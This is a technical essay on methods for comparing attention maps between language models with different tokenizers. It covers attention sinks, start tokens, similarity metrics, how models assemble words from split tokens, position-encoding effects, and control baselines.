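Pooling gives two maps the same words as rows and columns, but a single column can still determine the similarity score. In many heads, most of the attention goes to the first token, whatever it is, which is called an attention sink. If only one model has a start token, its sink is outside the text, while the other model's sink is the first real word. Heads that work the same way can then look very different.

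### Why the first token becomes a sink

Under causal attention, every later token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention therefore never mixes information from other tokens into the first token's vector. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed the effect of this in Llama 3.1-8B in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* Within two layers, the model turns the unmixed vector into a very large one that points in almost the same direction for every text, so later heads can find it easily.

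*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by forcing the 16th token of each text to attend only to itself. The share of heads with a sink on that token rose from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B and from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B. Giving the first token's key the position code of a later token had little effect.

Sinks are useful because a head's softmax weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first token in Llama 3-8B has a much smaller value vector than other tokens. Attending to it therefore adds little to the head's output. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the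 start token.

### How large the sinks are

To measure sinks, Gu and colleagues average the weight that each head gives the first token over all rows of the map. A head counts as having a sink if this average exceeds 0.3, and the sink rate is the share of such heads in the model. Kiya and colleagues used the same measure on 100 Wikipedia extracts of 64 tokens each:

| Model | Sink rate with a start token | Sink rate without one |
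|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.8% | 92.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | not tested | 81.7% |
| Pythia-1B | not tested | 73.4% |

Gu and colleagues report 77% for GPT-2 XL. Llama and Qwen therefore form an attention sink on the first real token when no start token precedes it, but Mistral hardly does. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding attention window, which often excluded the start token during training. In the Llama models they tested, removing the start token weakened the sink only in the first two layers.

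The share of heads with sinks also varies with model size. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 46% of the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Two models from one family can therefore differ in how much attention is left for the text.

Sinks depend little on the content of the text. When Gu and colleagues gave Llama 3-8B random tokens, its sink rate was still 91%, compared with 99% on natural text. A sink that two models share is therefore weak evidence that they process a text the same way.

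In gpt-oss, the learned term in the softmax can absorb some of the attention that would otherwise go to a sink token, but perhaps not all of it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a similar term in its own model absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. In the gpt-oss layers with a 128-token window, tokens after the 128th cannot attend to the first token, which affects 384 of the 512 rows in a 512-token text.

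### Two misleading scores

Two invented cases show how a sink can distort a comparison in either direction. Both use the row for "grew" in "the unhappiness grew", with very small weights rounded to zero.

In the first case, neither model has a start token and both put a sink of 0.7 on "the". One head gives its remaining 0.3 to "unhappiness", and the other gives it to "grew". The cosine similarity is

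$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} = 0.845$$

although the heads disagree completely about everything except the sink. The score would be even higher if each head spread its remaining attention over many words. With a sink of 0.57, the GPT-2 average, and the rest divided equally among ten words in one head and ten different words in the other, the cosine is 0.946.

In the second case, both heads give 0.7 to the first token and 0.3 to "unhappiness", but only model A has a start token:

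| | Start token | the | unhappiness | grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Model B** | none | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Model A, start token dropped and row renormalised** | | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows have a cosine similarity of only 0.394, even though the heads behave alike, because the researcher has removed the sink from one model and left it in the other. This mistake is easy to make with software that discards special tokens, because the code is identical for both models.

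### Comparing the remedies

A good treatment should bring the cosine close to 0 in the first case and to 1 in the second. The table assumes that an added start token takes over the whole sink:

| Treatment | Different heads, shared sink | Same behaviour, one start token |
|---|---|---|
| Drop any start token | 0.845 | 0.394 |
| Merge any start token into the first span | 0.845 | 1 |
| Drop any start token and the first span in both models | 0 | 1 |
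| Add a start token to both models and keep its column | 0.845 | 1 |
| Add a start token to both models, then drop its column | 0 | 1 |

Merging the start token into the first span puts both models' attention sinks in the same position and preserves each row's total. However, the shared sink still dominates the similarity score, and the merge hides any real attention to the first word.

**Dropping the first span** solves both problems and removes only one word per text, which hardly matters in a long document. The researcher should also drop the first word's row. Once the start token's column is gone, that word can attend only to itself, so the row is identical in both models however much their attention differs elsewhere. For gpt-oss, the researcher can first put the attention that goes to no token in an extra column, then drop that column along with the start token's.

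**Adding a start token** to the input of both models keeps the first word but requires a new run. In Qwen and GPT-2, the end-of-text token can serve as the start token. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters, and their results suggest that this is fairly safe. In a model trained with such a token only as a boundary between documents, putting it in front of the text left the sink rate at 65% and changed the loss (the prediction error) from 2.70 to 2.69.

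Removing a start token is riskier than adding one. In a model trained with one always at the front, removing it cut the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The effect varies among larger models. Peng and colleagues found that removal raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss only from 2.66 to 2.79 and slightly lowered Mistral's. Barbero and colleagues found that removal made Gemma 7B's attention maps much smoother. Removing Gemma's start token to match Qwen's input would therefore compare Qwen with a version of Gemma that behaves abnormally.

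Liang and colleagues **remove outliers** before resizing their maps, which doesn't require knowing where the sink is. However, a cut-off of three standard deviations cannot remove anything from a row of ten or fewer weights. Even in the most extreme row, with one weight of 1 and the rest 0, the large weight is √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the mean, which exceeds 3 only from *n* = 11. In longer rows, the rule can remove what the researcher wants to study. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token in a row of 60, the cut-off is about 0.36, so the rule removes the weight that shows the head's main behaviour.

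Another option is to multiply each attention weight by the size of the vector that the head adds to its output from that token, which shrinks sinks with small value vectors. When Maiorca and colleagues did this in a comparison of 67 models, the average agreement between each model and the rest rose only from 0.861 to 0.867. They used rank correlation on averages over all heads, which depends little on the size of a single sink. The effect on the cosine similarity of individual heads could be much larger.

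For most comparisons, the best choice is to add a start token to any model that lacks one, check that its loss hardly changes, and drop the start token's column before scoring. If a new run isn't possible, the researcher can drop the first span in both models.

Either way, the study should report how much attention it removed, because that amount is also informative. For the apostrophe head in Gemma, the weight on the start token shows when the head is inactive. Heads in two models could have the same conditional distribution over words but be active in different places, and only the sink column would show the difference.

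Renormalising can also magnify noise. If a head in each model puts 0.98 of its attention on the sink, and one splits the remaining 0.02 into 0.012 and 0.008 while the other splits it into 0.008 and 0.012, the total variation distance between them is 0.004 before dropping the sink and 0.2 after dropping it and renormalising. Weighting each row by the attention left after the drop keeps rows like these from dominating the average.

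### Chat templates, punctuation and line breaks

Chat formatting can add more sinks near the start. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*) found sinks on the start token and the two chat-template tokens after it in a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar effect in image generators that use a language model to read the prompt, where the template tokens are the main sinks.

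Using plain text avoids this problem. If a study needs chat-tuned models in their normal format, researchers can remove everything the template adds before the text from both maps. Removing only the start token would leave the template's attention sinks in place.

Sinks can also appear in the middle of a text. *ART* (Luo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found them on full stops, colons and line breaks. Wong and colleagues ran 30 long solutions to mathematics problems through many models and counted the sinks that first appear in later layers than the start-token sink. They found none in Llama-3.1-8B, 134 in Qwen3-8B and 7,662 in Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3-14B, about 20% of these sinks were on line breaks and 14% were on the digit 1.

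These counts show where sinks form but not how much attention they receive, because the researchers identified sinks by how closely a token's hidden state resembled the start token's. Attention and hidden states can change separately. In one experiment in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), adding a gate to the attention layers halved the largest hidden values but did not clearly change the attention on the first token. Wong and colleagues found that the later sinks receive less attention than the start token.

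So in a comparison between Llama and Qwen, dropping the first span may leave extra sinks in Qwen's maps. Dropping those sinks from Qwen alone would repeat the mistake in the second invented case, so the comparison has to drop the same spans from both models. A simple approach is to list every span that receives unusually high average attention in either model, then compute the score with and without those spans.

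Tokenizers complicate this step because they treat line breaks differently. Qwen2-7B forms sinks on several tokens, including a full stop joined to a line break, which another tokenizer may split in two. Shared-boundary spans keep the full stop and line break together, so summing attention within each span puts the sink in the same place for both models.

Punctuation does not seem to account for the agreement between models when a study averages over all heads, though individual heads may behave differently. In data from Maiorca and colleagues, deleting punctuation and whitespace raised the mean correlation between two models from 0.761 to 0.771.

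### What each score measures

All six scores below rank the two invented cases in the wrong order, with the heads that disagree about the text coming out as more similar than the heads that behave alike. Higher values mean greater similarity for the first three scores, and lower values mean greater similarity for the last three.

| Score | Different heads, shared sink | Same behaviour, start token dropped from one |
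|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.845 | 0.394 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Difference in entropy, in bits | 0 | 0.88 |

Changing the score therefore can't replace handling the sink properly. The scores do differ in how they react to pooling.

**Cosine similarity** depends mostly on the largest weights, and merging tokens can raise or lower it. Merging raises it if two heads attend to different fragments of the same word. For an example of the opposite, suppose one head has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and another has 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.6. Merging the middle two tokens, which belong to one word, lowers the cosine from 0.38 to 0.31, because the first head now has a single weight of 0.6 where the second has zero, instead of two weights of 0.3.

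**Pearson correlation** is the cosine after subtracting the mean from each list, so it depends on how many units there are. With only two spans, it can only be 1 or −1, or undefined if either row is uniform. It also changes when the masked cells above the diagonal are included. The rows 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 have a correlation of −0.93. Adding seven masked cells, which are zero in both models, raises it to 0.68, while the cosine stays at 0.76. A study that uses Pearson correlation has to leave out the masked cells.

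**Spearman correlation** uses only the order of the weights, so a sink counts as one item in the ranking whether its weight is 0.3 or 0.9. But the order of many tiny weights matters as much as the order of the few large ones. Pooling can also change the order. If a word is split into three tokens of 0.2 each, each token ties with a one-token word of 0.2 before pooling, but their sum of 0.6 ranks above it afterwards. Pooling also leaves fewer items to rank. With three words and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

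**Total variation distance** has the simplest meaning for a single row. It is the share of attention that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If both heads put the same weight *s* on a shared sink, the distance *D* over the whole row is

$$D = (1 - s)\,D_{\text{rest}}$$

where *D*<sub>rest</sub> is the distance after dropping the sink and renormalising. With a sink of 0.9, the distance can't exceed 0.1, however much the heads disagree about the text. A published distance of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also gives the size of the sink.

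**Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares each distribution with the average of the two. It runs from 0 to 1 when measured in bits, and a shared sink shrinks it by the same factor of 1 − *s*. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it stays finite when one model gives zero weight to a word that the other attends to.

**Entropy** measures how widely a head spreads its attention, but not where. In the first invented case, the two heads attend to different words but have the same entropy, so the difference is 0. Entropy also depends more directly on the number of tokens than the other scores do.

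### Why merging cannot raise a distance

If the researcher merges the same units in both distributions and adds their weights, merging never makes two heads look less alike under total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence. It can make them look less alike under cosine similarity or the correlations.

For total variation, let *p* and *q* be the two distributions, and let *P*<sub>G</sub> and *Q*<sub>G</sub> be their totals over a group *G* of merged units. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

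$$\left|P_G - Q_G\right| = \left|\sum_{i \in G} (p_i - q_i)\right| \le \sum_{i \in G} \left|p_i - q_i\right|$$

Adding this up over all groups and halving both sides proves the claim. The distance falls whenever a group contains one unit that gets more weight from *p* and another that gets more from *q*, because the two differences partly cancel.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one from *p* and one from *q* to their average *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2. Merging the average gives the same result as averaging the merged distributions, so it is enough to look at one divergence. Its terms within a group can be rewritten as

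$$\sum_{i \in G} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{m_i} = P_G \log \frac{P_G}{M_G} + P_G \sum_{i \in G} \frac{p_i}{P_G} \log \frac{p_i / P_G}{m_i / M_G}$$

The first term on the right is what remains after merging. The last sum is the divergence between the two distributions inside the group, which is never negative. Merging discards this sum, so the total cannot increase. Groups with no weight in *p* contribute nothing to either side.

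The loss can be complete. Suppose two heads of model B give "the" and "grew" 0.2 each, but one gives the remaining 0.6 to *un* and the other gives it to *ness*:

| | the | un | happi | ness | grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First head** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Second head** | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The total variation distance is 0.6 when computed over tokens and 0 when computed over words. The word-level comparison is enough for finding which word a head attends to, but it hides the whole effect from someone studying how models process prefixes and suffixes.

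A distance measured on words is therefore never larger than the distance measured on the shared spans inside them. Merging those spans can't produce a large distance between words, though it may hide differences within words. This result doesn't cover the step from each model's own tokens to shared spans, because the models have no common token-level distance before that step. It also doesn't cover averaging over keys or dropping a sink and renormalising, either of which can raise a distance.

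Entropy follows an exact rule instead of an inequality. If *H* is the entropy and *P*<sub>w</sub> is the total weight on word *w*, then

$$H_{\text{tokens}} = H_{\text{words}} + \sum_{w} P_w\, H_{\text{within } w}$$

If a head gives each of model B's five tokens an attention weight of 0.2, the entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Summing the weights within each word gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which have an entropy of 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits are the entropy within "unhappiness", which is 0.6 times log₂ 3.

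The same head in model A spreads its attention evenly over three tokens, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. B's attention looks 0.74 bits more spread out than A's when measured by token, but 0.21 bits more concentrated when measured by word. The tokenizer alone accounts for both differences.

Dividing each entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of available tokens, gives 1 for both models, so the discrepancy disappears for this head. A discrepancy remains for a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the long word in both models. Its normalized entropy is 0.86 in model A and, if the fragments share the 0.6 equally, 1 in model B.

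### Why early positions collect more attention

Early tokens receive more attention under a causal mask even without a sink. A head that treats all available tokens equally gives each of them 1/*i* in row *i*. Some real heads come close to this, such as those that Luo and colleagues show in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Averaged over all *T* rows, the attention to token *j* is

$$\bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=j}^{T} \frac{1}{i}$$

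For five tokens, this gives 0.457, 0.257, 0.157, 0.090 and 0.040. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token receives about 11 times as much attention as the 500th.

The trend has two causes. More rows can attend to an early token, and early rows divide their attention among fewer tokens. Averaging only over the rows that can attend to a token corrects for the first cause but not the second. In the five-token example, the averages still fall from 0.457 for the first token to 0.200 for the last.

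Any two models with causal attention share this trend, so it raises the correlation between their average attention profiles. Suppose one head gives the second and fourth tokens twice the attention expected from the trend, while another does the same for the third and fifth. The Spearman correlation between their profiles is 0.50, even though the extra attention goes to different tokens. Dividing each profile by the trend lowers the correlation to −0.67.

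For a full map, multiplying every weight in row *i* by *i* has a similar effect, since it expresses each weight as a multiple of its value under uniform attention. Maiorca and colleagues instead subtract the average profile at each relative position before computing correlations.

The mask also skews the cosine in studies that flatten a whole map into one long list. For an equal-weight head, the squares of the weights in row *i* add up to 1/*i*, so the short early rows dominate the score. In a map of 100 tokens, the first ten rows account for 56% of the sum of squares. Scoring each row separately and then averaging avoids this skew.

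Short texts can make a head without a sink appear to have one. With nine tokens, an equal-weight head gives the first token an average of 0.314, which is above the usual threshold of 0.3. With ten tokens, the average falls below the threshold, to 0.293. The same head could therefore be classed as a sink under one tokenizer but not another when the phrase is about that long. Kiya and colleagues warn that text length affects this kind of threshold, and Gu and colleagues recommend a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. A fixed number of tokens can still cover different amounts of text under different tokenizers, so a comparison between families should also report the average weight on the first token.

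## When tokenization changes the attention itself

Careful pooling and scoring put two maps in the same units, but the models may still have attended differently because they received different tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, by Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, gives the example of "patrolling", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into *pat* and *rolling*, neither of which is close in meaning to the word. A model that has "patrolling" as a single token starts with a vector for the whole word, while Llama 2 has to build one from the two pieces. This process, called detokenization, happens partly in the attention step, so it affects the map.

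### How a model assembles a word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, ran the experiments that much later work builds on, mostly with Llama 2-7B. They split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "cats", into pieces, such as *ca* and *ts*. At each layer, they checked whether the last piece's hidden state was closer to the whole word's input vector than to any other token's. This held for more than 80% of the words at layer 15 of 32, and for 93.2% in at least one layer.

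Words that the tokenizer always splits have no input vector of their own. The researchers took the hidden state of each such word's last piece and inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the right word.

They also measured attention directly. For 5,571 two-token words, they averaged the attention weight from the second token to the first and compared it with the weight from whole-word tokens to the token before them. The second tokens gave the previous token much more attention than whole-word tokens did in the first two or three layers, but less in later layers.

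If only one of two models splits a word, that model's early layers will therefore probably have extra attention inside the word, and pooling will place that attention on the diagonal. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two groups contained different words, and tokenizers mostly split rare ones. The comparison also doesn't show how much a split word attends to the word before it.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) located the process more precisely with activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another and measures the effect. They paired split words that end in the same piece, such as *po* + *or* and *err* + *or*. Llama 2-7B assembles "poor" well and "error" badly. Near the end of the network, the last piece's hidden state has a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the whole-word version for "poor", but only 0.48 for "error".

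They copied the attention output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one, across thousands of such pairs. Doing this at layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap to the successful word. On a measure that also works for ordinary phrases, the figure was 50.8% for split words and 6.2% for pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". The layer's attention therefore does something for split words that it mostly doesn't do for neighbouring words.

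Almost all of the effect came from the value vectors. Copying the queries, keys or attention weights made a negligible difference, so a word the model assembles and one it fails to assemble can have nearly the same attention map. But both words in each pair have two pieces, and the heads probably attend to the first piece in both cases. The experiment doesn't test whether a split word and a whole word produce the same map.

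An attention map also shows only part of how a model combines the pieces of a split word. It leaves out the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately after the attention step and combines the incoming signal with the word's last piece. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the feed-forward updates that carried the full word, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%.

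Where a word is split matters, as well as how many pieces it is split into. When "advanced" is split into *ad* and *vanced*, Llama 2 predicts nearly the same next tokens as it does for the whole word. When it is split into *advance* and *d*, Llama 2 predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if *d* were the start of "draft" or "diet". Two tokenizers with equal fertility can therefore affect a model differently. However, Busigin and Pinter studied only artificial splits of words that have their own token, and a model may handle its tokenizer's usual splits better because it saw them throughout training.

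### Heads that join the pieces

Some attention heads, called subword joiner heads, specialise in joining the pieces of a word. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, researchers first found them in translation models in 2019. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) looked for them in Llama 2-7B using 1,000 sentences of web text. They measured how much each earlier token contributed to a head's output, rather than relying on attention weights alone. The joiner heads were in the lower layers, where they were among the most important heads only when the current token was a later piece of a word.

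When every word in a text is a single token, such a head has no pieces to join, so its map shows what it does when idle, which may be attending to a sink. Averaging over a long English text would hide the difference between a model with pieces to join and one without, since most words are single tokens in both models.

In Llama 2, three heads in layer 1 account for much of the effect that Busigin and Pinter measured. Patching one closed 17% of the gap, and patching all three closed 39%. In longer words, the middle pieces pass information along. When the researchers corrupted all the middle pieces of five-token words at layer 2, the similarity of the last piece to the whole word fell by 21%. So the last piece may get information about the first without attending to it directly. Summing attention within the word includes these steps, while looking only at the weight from the last piece to the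 first would miss some.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found joining behaviour in GPT-2 small without running the model. In its first layer, each input is the sum of a token vector *e* and a position vector *p*, so a head's attention score before scaling and the softmax divides into six terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

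*W* and *b* come from the head's weights, and each *σ* is a normalising factor. The first term measures how well two tokens go together, regardless of their positions. In one head, the two tokens that scored highest with *iens*, out of all 50,257, were *sap* and *Al*, which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". Over the whole vocabulary, this head's scores separated common token pairs from others with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

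The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens, so the head favours tokens that are both close and likely to belong to the same word. Splitting the text differently changes both parts of the score, because it changes which tokens are present and how far apart they are.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether models need attention between characters that normally form one token. They gave Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models questions split into single characters and blocked this attention. Accuracy fell substantially when the block started in the early layers and much less when it started later. Blocking the attention in only the first five layers also made the original tokens harder to recover from the hidden states. As the paper defines the block, it also stops each character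 from attending to itself, which could explain some of these effects.

### How deep the effect goes

Early layers attend more locally in general. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that they give a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do. How many layers a model needs to assemble a word, however, varies widely. Busigin and Pinter recorded the first layer at which the last piece's state carried enough information to close 80% of the gap. These are some of their 12 models, with layers again counted from 0:

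| Model | Layers | Position encoding | Words in two pieces | Words in four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | rotary | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | rotary | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | rotary | 1 | 5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | learned | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | learned | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | learned | 7 | 17 |

GPT-J and OPT both use GPT-2's tokenizer and are about the same size, yet GPT-J finishes two-piece words at layer 1 and OPT at layer 10, so the tokenizer can't explain the difference. Position encoding is the best candidate because it separates the models that finish early from those that finish late throughout the sample. GPT-J uses a rotary encoding, which builds the distance between two tokens into the attention score, while OPT uses a learned encoding, which gives every position its own vector. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the encoding alone.

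The same layer number can therefore correspond to different stages of processing when a model is compared with GPT-2. At layer 4, Llama 2 has finished processing most two-piece words, but GPT-2 XL has not. Low similarity at that layer may come from this difference in timing rather than from differences in the heads' functions.

Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl's method for giving a model a new tokenizer requires its attention output to match the original's at a chosen layer. In an ablation, they varied that layer while moving Gemma 3 4B to a Ukrainian tokenizer that fits about 50% more text into each token. Matching at the third layer gave 37.1% on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, and matching at the fifth gave 60.9%. The gains levelled off at about a third of the model's depth, and matching at the final layers gave slightly worse results.

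This suggests that the direct effects of splitting words are concentrated in the first third of the network. Once the states there match, the later layers, which the training leaves unchanged, receive nearly the same input as before. A longer run with Gemma 3 12B, matched at the 12th layer, is consistent with this. The model received more than 80,000 new tokens and averaged 77.27 on two comprehension benchmarks, down from 78.18.

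Matching every layer up to the fifth scored 35.1% on Belebele, compared with 60.1% for matching the fifth alone. Perhaps the early layers have to attend differently to whole words and to pieces to reach the same state, so forcing them to agree hurts performance. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and a problem with the combined training objective could produce the same result.

The ablation shows where matching helps training, which is only indirect evidence of where attention maps differ, but it is still a good reason to report similarity layer by layer. If two families differ only in the first third of their layers, word assembly is a likely cause. A difference that continues into later layers needs another explanation, such as training, architecture or the effects of distance.

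### Distance in tokens and in text

In "the unhappiness grew", "the" is two tokens before "grew" in model A and four tokens before it in model B. The distance differs even though the text is the same, because models measure distance in tokens.

Rotary encoding turns the query and key vectors by an angle that grows with their position. For one pair of coordinates that turns by *θ* per token, the contribution to the attention score is

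$$|q|\,|k| \cos\big(\varphi + (i-j)\,\theta\big)$$

where *φ* is the angle between the query and the key before rotation. With lengths of 1, *φ* = 0 and *θ* = 0.5 radians, the contribution is cos 1 = 0.54 in model A and cos 2 = −0.42 in model B. The same word pair raises the score in one model and lowers it in the other. Real heads combine many pairs of coordinates, some of which turn so slowly that two extra tokens hardly matter, and training can also compensate. The example shows only that the input to the calculation differs.

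A sliding window has a sharper effect because it sets attention beyond a certain number of tokens to zero. The Ukrainian tokenizer that Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl made for Gemma 3 12B raises the average from 2.98 characters per token to 4.44. With the 1,024-token window of Gemma 3's local layers, the consequences are:

| Tokenizer | Characters per token | Text inside the window | Distance to a word 4,000 characters back |
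|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.98 | 3,052 characters | 1,342 tokens |
| Extended | 4.44 | 4,547 characters | 901 tokens |

A local layer can attend to that word with the extended tokenizer, but with the original tokenizer only the layers with full attention can reach it directly. No pooling rule can recover the missing local attention weights, because the model never computed them.

Keeping each Ukrainian text under about 3,000 characters would avoid most of this problem, although the exact limit depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. In English, differences in architecture matter far more than differences in tokenization. At four characters per token, the 128-token window in gpt-oss covers about 500 characters, while the window in Gemma's local layers covers more than 4,000.

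Measures of local attention have the same weakness when they count distance in tokens. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the last ten words. If every word is one token, the last five tokens get 0.50 of the attention. If the words average 1.5 tokens and the head divides each word's share equally among its pieces, the last five tokens get about 0.33. The head covers the same text but looks less local in the second case. Counting distance in words or characters removes this error.

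### Numbers

The number 365 is one token for Llama 3 and gpt-oss but three for Qwen and Gemma. Ferrando and Voita found that, in Llama 2, first digits and later digits form separate clusters according to which heads and feed-forward blocks contribute to processing them. A model with one token for 365 has no separate tokens for the later digits. Summing attention over the number's tokens gives it one row and one column in every model, but the Qwen row still comes from a model that combines three tokens to process the number.

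Digits also repeat much more often than longer groups. The *Primer* describes duplicate token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. After 21 random digits, the chance that the next single digit has already appeared is

$$1 - 0.9^{21} = 89\%$$

If the tokenizer cuts the same digits into groups of three, there are seven earlier groups and 1,000 possible values for the next one, so the chance is

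$$1 - 0.999^{7} = 0.7\%$$

A duplicate token head in Qwen would almost always have an earlier copy to attend to, while the same kind of head in Llama 3 rarely would. Numbers in real texts are less random, but the contrast remains large. Because it matters a lot in mathematics, though little in ordinary prose, a study of mathematical text should score numbers separately from words.

### Error or finding?

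Suppose Qwen's early heads keep more attention inside numbers than Llama's. If the question is how the two models process invoices, this difference is a valid finding even if tokenization causes it, because each model always runs with its own tokenizer. A comparison that removed the effect of tokenization would describe models that nobody uses. The same applies to methods such as *IAM* and *SmallKV*, which use one model's attention to speed up another. These methods depend on how well the actual attention maps agree, whatever the reason.

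The same result can't show on its own whether Qwen and Llama have learned different ways of handling numbers, because the difference in tokenization is a confound. Llama might keep just as much attention inside a number if it also received the digits one by one. A claim about learned mechanisms has to separate how each model processes its tokens from how its tokenizer splits the text.

Giving both models the same tokens seems to solve this, but equal tokens aren't equally familiar. Yang, Yang and colleagues gave three models the same questions as single characters, and the results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, differed greatly:

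| Model | Accuracy with usual tokens | Change with characters | Original tokens recovered, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Model size explains part of this, since smaller Qwen and Gemma models also lost more accuracy than larger ones. But Qwen2.5-3B lost only 6.7 points, far less than the Llama model of about the same size. If their attention maps differed on this input, the two models could be using different mechanisms, or Llama could be worse at processing text split in a way that almost never appeared in its training data. Forcing models to use the same tokens can therefore add differences in attention as well as remove them.

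It is therefore better to keep the models' normal tokenizers for the main result, and to treat any effect of tokenization as part of that result. A claim about mechanisms then needs a separate estimate of the tokenizer's share, for example from feeding one model the same text in two tokenizations. What counts as a nuisance depends on the claim:

| Difference | Models as they are | Mechanisms on equal input |
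|---|---|---|
| More attention inside split words | finding | confound |
| A window that covers more text because tokens are longer | finding | confound |
| More repeated tokens in numbers | finding | confound |
| Slower word assembly in GPT-2 | finding | finding, if it persists with the same splits |
| Double counting or shifted character ranges | error | error |

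## Controls that separate the tokenizer from the model family

Suppose a comparison gives two Llama models a similarity of 0.90, but Llama and Qwen only 0.68. The gap of 0.22 could come from the tokenizers, the training data, the architecture or chance differences between training runs. A control repeats the procedure on models or texts for which some of these causes are absent. These are the most useful ones:

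| Control | What it isolates | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Two models on different documents | agreement that does not depend on the text | This is the floor. A score near it is no evidence of similarity. |
| Retrained copies of one model | chance differences between training runs | This is the ceiling. A cross-family score near it leaves little to explain. |
| One model, two tokenizations of one text | the direct effect of different splits | Any fall below a perfect score comes from the splits. |
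| A same-tokenizer pair on the cross-family spans | the effect of the alignment step | A change from the pair's usual score comes from the alignment. |
| Models from different laboratories with one tokenizer | the tokenizer, without a shared developer | If these pairs are no closer than other cross-laboratory pairs, the tokenizer explains little. |
| Models that differ only in their tokenizer | the tokenizer's whole effect, including on training | The distance below the ceiling is the tokenizer's effect. |
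| Whole words and split words, scored separately | splits inside words | A gap on words that both models keep whole needs another explanation. |
| All of the above with a second pooling rule | the choice of rule | A conclusion that changes depends on the rule. |

Every control has to treat start tokens the same way as the main comparison and use the same text length and score. Otherwise, a difference between the control and the main result could come from the change in procedure.

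### Setting the floor and the ceiling

To find the floor, the score heads can reach without shared content, the researcher gives each model a different document, cuts both documents to the same number of spans and scores the maps as usual. Some heads still score highly. For example, two heads that spread their attention evenly have a cosine similarity of 1 on any pair of documents, so their perfect score on a shared document doesn't show that they respond to its content. If the study searches for the best-matching head, the researcher should run the same search when measuring the floor, because searching raises scores by itself.

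The ceiling comes from retraining the same model with a different random seed, the number that determines its starting weights and other random choices. Few researchers can afford to retrain a large Llama or Qwen model, but EleutherAI's small Pythia models come with copies trained from different seeds. A base model and its chat-tuned version are a poor substitute because the chat-tuned version starts from the base model's trained weights.

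With a floor *f* and a ceiling *c*, a score *s* can be rescaled as

$$r = \frac{s - f}{c - f}$$

so that 0 means no more agreement than on different documents, and 1 means as much as between retrained copies.

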